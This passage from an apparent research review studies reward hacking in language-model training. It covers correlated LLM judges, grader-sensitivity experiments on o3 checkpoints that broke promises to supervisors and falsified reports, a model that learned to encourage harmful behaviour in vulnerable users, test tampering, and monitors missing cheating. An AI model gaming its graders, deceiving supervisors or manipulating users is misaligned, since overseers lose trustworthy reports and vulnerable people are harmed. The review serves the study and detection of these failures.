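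Two LLM judges and human annotators then checked whether the attacks had produced worse responses. For attacks on the Llama-based Nemotron reward model, the annotators confirmed 83% and the judge DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. For attacks on the other two reward models, Llama 405B confirmed 99% and 82%. Bukharin and colleagues note that LLM judges may themselves be fooled. A weakness shared by the two Llama models could explain the low figure, but so could sensitivity to the order of the responses, because an attack also counted as unconfirmed if the judge's preference changed when the responses were swapped.

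### Correlated judges

Judges with no obvious connection also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families the same 1,000 items from each of several datasets and recorded which ones each judge got wrong. If $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $n$ judges carries about as much information as

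$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. When the errors are unrelated, $r$ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. When they are identical, $r$ is 1 and nine judges count as one. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.44} \approx 2.0$$

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding judges would hardly help, because the number of effective votes approaches $1/r$ as the number of judges $n$ grows, and that limit is between 2.3 and 2.6 at these correlations. A three-judge panel with a correlation of 0.44 would have only about 1.6 effective votes.

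Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly. On the sentence test, pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined judges from different families. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

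Ambiguous items do not seem to explain the judges' shared errors. The sentence test takes the majority view of 100 people as correct, so on items where people disagree, all nine judges could be marked wrong for siding with a reasonable minority. But when Kohli kept only the items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had just 2.7 effective votes. The result was no better on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

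This correlation gives a baseline for the transfer rate. If two judges each make errors at rate $e$, the chance that the second errs on an item the first got wrong is

$$e + r(1 - e)$$

On the sentence test, the average error rate was 32.5%, so a second judge would share about 59% of the first judge's mistakes (0.325 + 0.39 × 0.675), even though no policy had trained against either. A 59% transfer rate between such judges would therefore not be evidence that training had found an especially general exploit. However, the calculation covers only ordinary items, and training may favour outputs that exploit a judge's less common weaknesses.

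### What transfer can say about sophistication

Some of the crudest known exploits transfer widely, so fooling many evaluators doesn't necessarily take more skill than fooling one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nearly empty answers, such as a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, on many judges. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time, while the rates were much lower for GPT-4o (14.6%) and o1 (6.0%). The exploit transfers because many judges have the same basic flaw. A policy can also learn it in training, since one of these openings was the phrase that took over 94% of outputs in the training run described earlier.

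A subtle exploit can transfer just as well, as the invented sorting program would. In a real example of transfer from a reward model to humans, people accepted more wrong answers from a model after RLHF. Transfer to a careful person is more informative than transfer to another LLM judge, because people are less likely to share an LLM's flaws.

A low transfer rate is ambiguous too. The exploits Adv-RM found included responses without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle, which worked because of quirks in particular reward models. But a policy with detailed information about its evaluator could also produce an exploit so specific to that evaluator that it worked on no other. The transfer rate would be near zero in both cases, although the second exploit takes far more ability to produce.

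Transfer is more useful for deciding which reference evaluators to trust. If exploits learned against a training judge usually also work on a second judge, the second judge is a poor check on that training, even if it is more accurate on ordinary answers. An evaluator that works differently, such as one that runs a program or solves the problem itself, may be a better check than another LLM judge with the same instructions.

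Developers might instead put several judges into the training reward and give reward only when all of them accept. But as with an auditor whose verdicts feed into training, the policy would learn exploits that every judge on the panel misses. Those exploits would likely work on similar judges outside the panel too, so the usual check with another LLM would be least reliable for the exploits developers most needed it to catch. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested methods for combining judges in reinforcement learning.

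## Whether the exploit depends on a model of its evaluator

Two policies can write the same exploit for different reasons. For one of them it is a habit: earlier rewards made the pattern more common, and exposure alone can explain why. The other represents what its evaluator accepts and writes the exploit because it expects to get away with it. A test of grader sensitivity is meant to separate these cases by changing only what the policy believes about its grader. ("Belief" here just means information that the model can recall and act on.)

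### Why training cannot separate them

The invented lookup program is written around the two tests in the prompt. A policy might write it because such programs have earned reward before, or because it has worked out that the grader runs only those two tests. The program earns the same reward either way, so training reinforces it equally. Collecting more outputs under the same evaluator won't show which explanation is right.

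A policy that writes lookup programs because of its model of the grader should stop as soon as it believes the grader has started running a hundred hidden tests, while a policy that writes them out of habit should continue despite that belief until new rewards train the habit out. Researchers can therefore test for the difference by keeping the task fixed, changing the policy's belief about the grader, and measuring its behaviour before any new rewards arrive.

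Retraining on a changed evaluator doesn't meet that standard, because the new rewards can alter the policy whether or not it represents the change in the evaluator. This may have happened when Beigi and colleagues blocked two of their three loopholes.

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told models that a grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, and found the results unstable. In one version of the prompt, adding a single line that labelled the task a "subtle bug" changed GPT-5.5's gaps of 19 and 40 percentage points in the grader's favour to gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. A model that reads about a conflict between its grader and its user may well infer that it is being tested, and its answer then depends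 on what it infers the test is for.

### Contrastive synthetic document finetuning

The main method in the paper, published in July 2026, puts the belief into the model's weights instead. The researchers begin by describing a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the two are swapped. The choice doesn't affect whether a program works.

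A language model then breaks each description into facts and expands them into memos, news articles, papers and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference. The documents cover what the grader and the users want, but never show an AI model acting on it, since a model could simply copy that behaviour. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each world. Finally, they give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions. If $R$ is that rate, the gap is

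$$\Delta = R(\text{grader wants comprehensions}) - R(\text{grader wants loops})$$

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the users.

The documents include an opposing party because of an early failure. When they covered only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users could follow a grader's preference because it assumes users share it. That assumption is hard to maintain when the documents give users the opposite preference.

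Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the party it was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed. On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the original model already leaned that way. The absolute size of a gap should therefore be interpreted with some caution, but a constant bias in the documents can't explain a change between two checkpoints.

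### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run that was part of training OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints had no safety training. In one experiment, the documents put finishing the task in conflict with honesty. The model then had to complete a coding task with a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

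| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In percentage points, the gap grew almost fivefold. Percentage points can be misleading near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move, so the paper mostly uses log-odds, $\ln \frac{R}{1-R}$. On that scale the gap also grew, from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

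Fine-tuning the late checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards completion barely changed how often it broke its promise, perhaps because it already expected graders to reward completion. Only the opposite belief changed the rate much. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

The evidence from coding style is broader. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models for each of four checkpoints, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew during training. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on some task sets but small or uncertain on others, including the standard programming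 exercises.

A rival explanation is that later checkpoints are better at remembering the documents while they work, and they do mention them more often. The gap still rose when the researchers repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this control is weak because on ten of the sets it left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs. However, the models almost never mentioned any party except the grader, although the documents gave each party equal space. Thinking of the grader more readily may therefore be part of being sensitive to it, rather than a confound to remove.

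The prompt-based version showed no consistent rise across the same checkpoints, which is also awkward. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the late checkpoint reasons more about being tested, and they note that it generally follows instructions less well. Both explanations are plausible. But they also see it as a point in the document method's favour that it shows the increase they expected, which is slightly circular.

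The researchers acknowledge other limits. The trend comes from one training run of one model family, on mostly short and simple tasks. Fine-tuning could have side effects that they didn't look for. The method needed a lot of adjustment to work, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't track its grader or that the documents didn't instill the intended belief. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted the belief.

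Training on an exploitable grader seems to greatly increase a model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to tamper with the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. This is consistent with Redwood's independent observation that gpt-oss-120b learned hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents didn't mention tampering with tests, so the models evidently learned something more general than that one trick.

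### Singling out vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) has earlier behavioural evidence of a policy that treats some evaluators differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, so the user in each conversation was also the evaluator. In one setting, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most of them rated sound advice highly, but a small group, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

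Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers showed it pairs of users who differed only in these character traits, its advice changed with the traits. Since the vulnerable users were so few, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

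The model's behavior is more than a fixed habit, because it clearly depends on who is evaluating it. But the model may not understand what vulnerable people approve of. Training may have linked harmful advice to a cue in the description, as it could have with any reliable cue. Consistent with this, the targeting still emerged when the descriptions didn't present the vulnerable users as gullible. A better test would give the trained model reason to believe that dependent users had begun to reward blunt advice, and check whether its advice changed without further training.

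Selection could also explain apparent evasion in another setting, where a booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings. After the researchers added an LLM judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had left this subtler behaviour as the one that still earned reward.

Later work mostly concerns how realistic the study is. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with human and simulated users and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic than the models, while the humans were less so. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to how people would rate the same replies. A polemical forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and recalls that OpenAI had to roll back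 an update. That case supports the general worry about user feedback but isn't evidence that the model picked out vulnerable people. Such targeting is also harder with paid annotators, because the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Knowing a loophole and using it

A policy might be able to explain how to fool its evaluator but not do it. Beigi and colleagues measured this ability directly in a June 2026 paper and called it proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation, or PRIME. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programming tasks with candidate programs. They asked whether each program solves the task, whether a limited evaluator such as an incomplete test suite would accept it, and how, if at all, it could pass while failing the task. Two LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of known exploits for which all three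 answers score at least 4.

| Model after training | PRIME score | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 82% | 48% |

Beigi and colleagues describe a threshold in scale because the smallest model developed neither the knowledge nor the behaviour, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. Size may also explain little of the difference between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The larger model appears to be instruction-tuned, unlike the smaller one, and instruction tuning alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 74%.

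A model's behaviour does not always reflect its knowledge. The Llama model had the highest PRIME score of the models compared but exploited the tests less than the other instruction-tuned ones, perhaps because of its safety training. An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model shows this more clearly. When the researchers replaced the faulty tests with complete ones partway through training, the exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed around 73%. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low exploit rate at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that a policy has unlearned the exploit.

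However, the PRIME questions reveal much of the answer by presenting the model with a finished exploit and suggesting that the evaluator may be incomplete. A good code reviewer could score highly without having trained against a faulty evaluator, and a policy that can explain a loophole might still write the exploit out of habit. Intervening on the model's activations gives better evidence of a causal role. Beigi and colleagues found internal directions associated with high-scoring answers and removed them while the model worked. The exploit rate fell by 26 points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. But more programs then failed the faulty tests outright, so removing the directions disrupted more than cheating.

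### What stated reasoning can show

Sometimes a model writes down what it is doing. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but attached metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint noted the conflict and gave an even number. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that such reasoning became more common during the same training run. On alignment tests, the share of outputs in which the model said it was probably in one rose from 2% to 20.6%.

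A policy can also act on a belief it doesn't state. On tests designed to draw out grader-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned trying to satisfy a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, according to a somewhat unreliable LLM judge. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the exploit explanations elicited by direct questions were missing from the model's own reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8, whose activations showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so its behaviour depended partly on that representation.

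A model can also reason about its evaluator without exploiting it. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it needed double quotes to get a good score, then wondered whether the real test was loyalty to OpenAI, and submitted single quotes. OpenAI's metagaming study also found that in a task about falsifying survey answers, reasoning about rewards increased over training, but the rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began.

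A model's stated reasons may be better evidence of its earlier training than of why it acts. The therapist model in the study by Williams and colleagues nearly always justified its harmful advice as for the user's own good. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) compared gpt-oss-20b with versions they had first trained to follow a written constitution. They rewarded all the models for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems, until the models did so about equally often. The constitution-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

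This also makes it hard to interpret reasoning that disappears. The deployed version of o3 had been through safety training. On the task with the falsified report, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of outputs at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. A keyword search wouldn't settle this, because during training the model had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it. Traces are useful for forming hypotheses about what a policy believes, but testing those hypotheses still requires changing the belief.

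### Testing a single exploit

Højmark and colleagues measure grader sensitivity as a trait of the policy, which is a fair objection to using any of this to grade individual exploits. The 86-point gap for gpt-oss-120b concerns its coding style and doesn't show whether its test tampering depends on beliefs about the grader. A policy that is very sensitive overall could still write a particular exploit out of habit.

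The method could be adapted, though none of these studies has done so. For an exploit $e$, the quantity of interest is

$$S_e = P(e \mid \text{believes the grader accepts } e) - P(e \mid \text{believes the grader rejects } e)$$

For the lookup program, one copy of the trained policy would learn from documents that the grader runs only the examples in the prompt. Another copy would learn that the grader also runs hidden tests on new lists. Both would learn that users want programs that work on every list. The original design reverses the users' wishes, but doing so here would require documents in which users want broken programs, which would be hard to believe. Both copies would then get the same tasks, without rewards.

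The policy from before reinforcement learning should go through the same procedure, because a model may react to the documents without having learned anything from its grader. Suppose this earlier policy writes the lookup program 3% of the time under one belief and 2% under the other, while the trained policy writes it 70% and 15% of the time. Sensitivity has risen from 1 percentage point to 55, so most of the lookup programs the trained policy writes under the first belief depend on what it believes about the grader, and the remaining 15 points look like habit. If the trained policy writes the sorting program 60% and 57% of the time, that exploit hardly depends on its belief about the grader.

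A low figure would need follow-up. The policy may not know that the sorting program fails on ties, in which case a stricter grader gives it no reason to write anything else. Asking it whether the program is correct, as the PRIME questions do, would help identify such cases. The policy may also be unable to produce a better solution, so the researchers should use tasks that it can solve honestly. They should also check that it recalls the documents while it works, not just when asked about them.

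A high figure would help to interpret exploits that work on only one evaluator. The policy may have stumbled on a quirk, or it may have tailored its output to what it knew about that evaluator. Only in the second case should the exploit disappear when the policy's belief about the evaluator changes. This test requires a lot of fine-tuning, with at least two fine-tuned copies for each exploit at every checkpoint. A study with many exploits would probably have to screen them with prompts first and fine-tune only for the few that seem to respond.

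## Why most studies count exploits without grading them

There is some research on each of the five measures, but usually in different studies. In the table, "yes" means that a study reports the measure in usable form, and "partly" means that the study leaves out something important, such as the false-alarm rate or a second time limit.

| Study | Discovery effort | Detection rate | Time to detection | Transfer rate | Grader sensitivity |
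|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Partly | – |
| *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Partly | – | – | – |
| Deng and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Beigi and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Zheng and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | – |
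| Deshpande and colleagues | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Marks and colleagues | – | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Wen and colleagues | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Liu and colleagues | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Højmark and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes |
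| Thaman | – | – | – | – | – |

None of these studies has a "yes" for more than one measure, and none has a "yes" for human time. Wen and colleagues come closest to combining measures, with entries in three columns. The transfer entry for Lyu and colleagues is a by-product of their audit, which recorded how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern. One judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, another on about 85% and a third on almost none. These rates don't show how often two judges accepted the symbol on the same problem.

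Fifteen studies are too few to show how rare joint measurement is in the whole literature. But all except Thaman's bear on at least one of the five measures, so a wider sample would probably have more gaps. Proposed reporting standards don't include these measures either. Gupta and Joshi's list of what studies of faulty graders should report includes the false-positive rate at the start and end of training, but not how hard an exploit was to find or how long a person needs to catch it.

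### The cost of a reliable verdict

To grade an exploit, researchers first have to know that the output is wrong, and open-ended tasks have no answer key. In the CHERRL environment, researchers can score every output with and without the planted bias, a comparison that ordinary training doesn't allow. Even there, deciding when an exploit began takes some judgement. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds for how far the two scores had separated and how common the favoured feature had become. The estimated onset of self-praise on health questions varied by only 6 steps, from 460 to 466, but the estimate for the rigid format ranged from step 301 to step 443.

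Answer keys also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. Such mistakes probably distort grading more than counting, because a correct answer marked wrong looks just like a very subtle exploit.

Human review is the obvious remedy, but it took 150 hours for the two tasks in the study by Wen and colleagues. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts people would have to read for different purposes. They were testing LLM scanners that look for benchmark flaws such as leaked answers, but the same arithmetic applies to exploits. Estimating how common a flaw is, to within five percentage points, takes about 200 transcripts if fewer than 10% of them contain it. Estimating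 a scanner's detection rate takes about 100 confirmed cases, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contain the flaw. At ten minutes per transcript, the first estimate would take about 33 hours and the second about 167. Mohl and colleagues mostly read transcripts that the scanners had flagged, and still struggled to reach 100 confirmed cases.

LLM judges cost less, but their errors are correlated, so the judge that labels the exploits may share the weakness the policy exploited. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* included an exploit in its dataset only if all three panel models rejected it. One of them, GPT-5.4, then wrote the one-sentence explanations that the researchers sorted into types of error. Any exploit that fooled GPT-5.4 is therefore missing from both the count and the error types.

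The panel also took a lot of compute, with three model calls for every criterion at every checkpoint. The researchers also tried a signal that takes less compute, which compares the probability the policy assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric. The signal peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score in all four main runs. A developer can use it to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify any exploits.

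### Planted flaws and private logs

Planting a flaw makes the exploits easy to identify but also largely determines how sophisticated they can be. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts from three exploit families in machine learning tasks, and 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents counted as reward hacking. The benchmark is meant to measure how readily agents take a shortcut, and the paper acknowledges that real research tasks offer subtler shortcuts.

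Lyu and colleagues could only name exploits that matched their 14 known patterns. Their detectors recognised all 6,123 known examples and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, but Lyu and colleagues warn that larger policies may find exploits the detectors miss. The hidden answer checker would still record such an exploit as a wrong answer that the judge accepted, so a study could set these unnamed cases aside for people to read.

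The policies are usually small as well. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the policies exceed 32 billion parameters. A likely reason is that larger models take more compute. Lyu and colleagues' whole project took about 242 GPU-hours, which was possible because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and most judges were small too.

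Outsiders normally get only a finished large model, without the developer's training logs and checkpoints, so they can't measure when an exploit first appeared. Højmark and colleagues could compare four checkpoints of o3 because their study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

Zheng and colleagues drew on more than 31,000 public agent runs and found that the benchmarks' own records almost never show whether an attempted exploit affected the reward. Some attempts relied on a weakness that the grader didn't have, and the annotators could judge these only because reward records and grader output were still available.

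### Exploits that nobody caught

An exploit enters a dataset only if somebody catches it. Suppose policies produce 100 crude exploits, of which auditors catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. Subtle exploits make up half of the total but only a tenth of the dataset. If a crude exploit scores 1 for sophistication and a subtle one scores 3, the true average is 2 and the dataset's average is 1.2. In general,

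$$\bar{s}_{\text{caught}} = \bar{s} + \frac{\text{Cov}(s, D)}{\bar{D}}$$

where $s$ is an exploit's sophistication and $D$ is the probability that somebody catches it. When auditors catch subtle exploits less often, the covariance is negative and the average in the dataset is too low.

The bias can go the other way for measures other than detectability. A dataset built with the monitor used by Wang and colleagues would overstate average discovery effort, because that monitor was better at catching exploits that took longer to learn. A dataset built with the rubric study's panel, which counts only unanimous rejections, would understate transfer.

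Trends are even harder to interpret. If better auditors catch 50 of the 100 subtle exploits instead of 10, the dataset's average grade rises from 1.2 to 1.7 even though the policies haven't changed. If the policies instead switch entirely to the subtle exploit, the original auditors catch 20 exploits instead of 100, which would make the problem seem 80% smaller when it had become harder to detect.

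Checking a sample of the outputs that the auditor cleared is sensible, but the sample has to be large. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no exploits. Finding none in 50 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs. The rules flagged 6.5% of all runs in the ordinary environment, so there could be nearly as many missed exploits as known ones. Thaman therefore describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

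*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) proposes looking for flaws in advance, because monitoring reveals a flaw only after an agent has exploited it. Its tool, BenchJack, searches a benchmark for weaknesses and builds a working exploit. This avoids waiting for an agent to exploit a flaw but, like any outside attack, it tests the benchmark and not the policy.

### Estimating how many are missing

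Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two auditors who search the same outputs independently. Say auditor A finds 40 exploits and auditor B finds 30, with 24 in common. B has found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all exploits, its 30 finds imply a total of 50:

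$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of exploits each auditor found, and $m is the number both found. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different exploits, which leaves about 4 exploits that neither has found.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to find an exploit A missed as one A found. This assumption fails when both auditors tend to miss the same exploits. If the log contains another 30 exploits that neither auditor can recognise, the three counts and the estimate of 50 stay the same, but the real total is 80 and the auditors have missed 34.

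The results of Mohl and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula on real data. Measured against human verdicts on leaked answers, one scanner caught 70% of the cases, the other caught 42%, and together they caught 75%. For every 100 real cases, the scanners would therefore find 70 and 42, with 37 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 79, which implies that both scanners missed only 4 cases, when they actually missed 25. The percentages have wide margins of error, but the human reviewers could see the scanners' output and may have overlooked some of the same cases, in which case the formula's underestimate is even larger.

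For ambiguous answer formats, another type of flaw in the same study, the calculation gives 125 cases for every 100 real ones, because the two scanners tended to catch different cases. False alarms also raise the estimate unless they are removed first, since they add to one auditor's total but add little to the overlap. Two similar language models used as auditors seem more likely to underestimate the total than to overestimate it. Pairing a model that reads the code with a program that runs it on random inputs should reduce shared blind spots, but could make the estimate too high.

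### What counts as one exploit

All of these totals depend on what counts as one exploit, which could be a single output, a pattern that many outputs share, or a broader strategy behind several patterns. If a training log contained 800 lookup programs, each scoring 1 for sophistication, and 200 sorting programs, each scoring 3, the average would be 1.4 counting every output and 2 counting each pattern once. Both patterns take advantage of thin tests, so counting by strategy would give only one exploit, with no obvious score.

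Whether exploits are counted by output or by pattern also affects capture-recapture estimates. If two auditors each read a different half of the log, they can't have any outputs in common, so a count by output would make the formula divide by zero. Yet the two auditors may have found exactly the same patterns.

Zheng and colleagues count repeated attempts through one loophole as a single episode and count independent routes separately. By these rules, the 314 runs with exploits in their collection contain 419 episodes. They also found that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit. In 106 episodes, the first and last steps of the exploit used different classes of weakness. Counting weaknesses instead of episodes would give a higher total and split up the combinations that arguably took the most skill.

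In the rubric study, the weak judge gave many more wrong credits than the strong one, but the types were not much worse. Results also depend on how broadly a pattern is defined. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's false-positive rate for one string could differ from the average for its family by up to 67 percentage points. They measured exposure using individual strings because training reinforces those.

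Counting outputs makes sense for estimating harm, since each bad output can do damage. Counting patterns is better suited to measuring discovery effort and the time to a first catch, because each pattern is discovered and first caught only once. A study can report both counts as long as it publishes the rule for grouping outputs into patterns.

### When a plain rate is enough

A developer deciding whether to patch an environment rarely needs to grade the exploits. Thaman compared ordinary environments with hardened ones, which had stricter checks and gave agents access to fewer files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). A developer could justify adopting the changes from these results without knowing how sophisticated the exploits were.

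Rates are also easy to reproduce. Thaman's classifier applies fixed rules to a log, so another researcher with the same log and rules should get the same count. The part of BenchShield that checks a run's structure needs no language model and takes under two minutes, whereas the full check with LLM auditors costs $5 to $10 per run. In Thaman's study, the agent runs alone cost $5 to $50 per episode, before any grading. Comparisons between organisations are less dependable. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that organisations use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts.

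An exploit rate is less useful when the weakness is in the definition of success. Zheng and colleagues estimated what six ways of isolating an agent from its grader would prevent. For four kinds of weakness, running the grader in a separate environment would close the exploited routes in 82% to 95% of affected tasks. None of the six would help where the success criteria were too weak. To fix those criteria, a developer has to know what the exploit looks like.

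An exploit rate that falls after a patch is also ambiguous, because the policy may have stopped exploiting the evaluator or switched to an exploit the rules don't detect. Thaman expects models to get better at finding subtler exploits as environments become harder to exploit. If that happens, the rate will be least informative in the environments that developers have patched most carefully.

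## What current benchmarks show as models become more capable

Claims about how reward hacking changes with capability rest largely on benchmarks that run many strong models on the same tasks. But these benchmarks test models after training has ended. A model that exploits a test may be repeating a habit from training or may have worked out the exploit during the test, and an exploit rate can't distinguish the two. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about the exploits that policies discover in training.

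### What each benchmark counts

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark offers shortcuts in multi-step tasks such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through logs. *EvilGenie* uses 154 hard programming problems and lets agents read and edit the tests. It detects exploits with hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. Any program that passes must have violated the instructions. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features. The hacking measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

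$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair faults in running software systems and used an LLM judge to score how suspicious each run looked.

| Benchmark | What it records | Models | Measure it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark, Thaman | Runs that break fixed rules | 13 | Detection rate, if auditors read the logs |
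| *EvilGenie* | Solutions that an LLM judge flags | 10 in the comparison over time | Detection rate |
| *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Several, in 3 coding agents | Transfer rate, if a third evaluator decides what is correct |
| *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues | Impossible tasks passed | 8 | Detection rate |
| *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues | Tiers of suspicion | 10 | Detection rate, if people settle the true verdicts |

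None of the five measures time to detection or grader sensitivity, and none can measure discovery effort in training steps.

ImpossibleBench has the most useful detection results, because passing one of its altered tasks is proof of cheating. Two Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs to larger projects. In some of the missed cases, the agent justified its change as backward compatibility and the monitor accepted that explanation. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the monitors also flagged some runs on the unaltered tasks, and most of the flagged runs that Zhong and colleagues checked by hand were real cheating.

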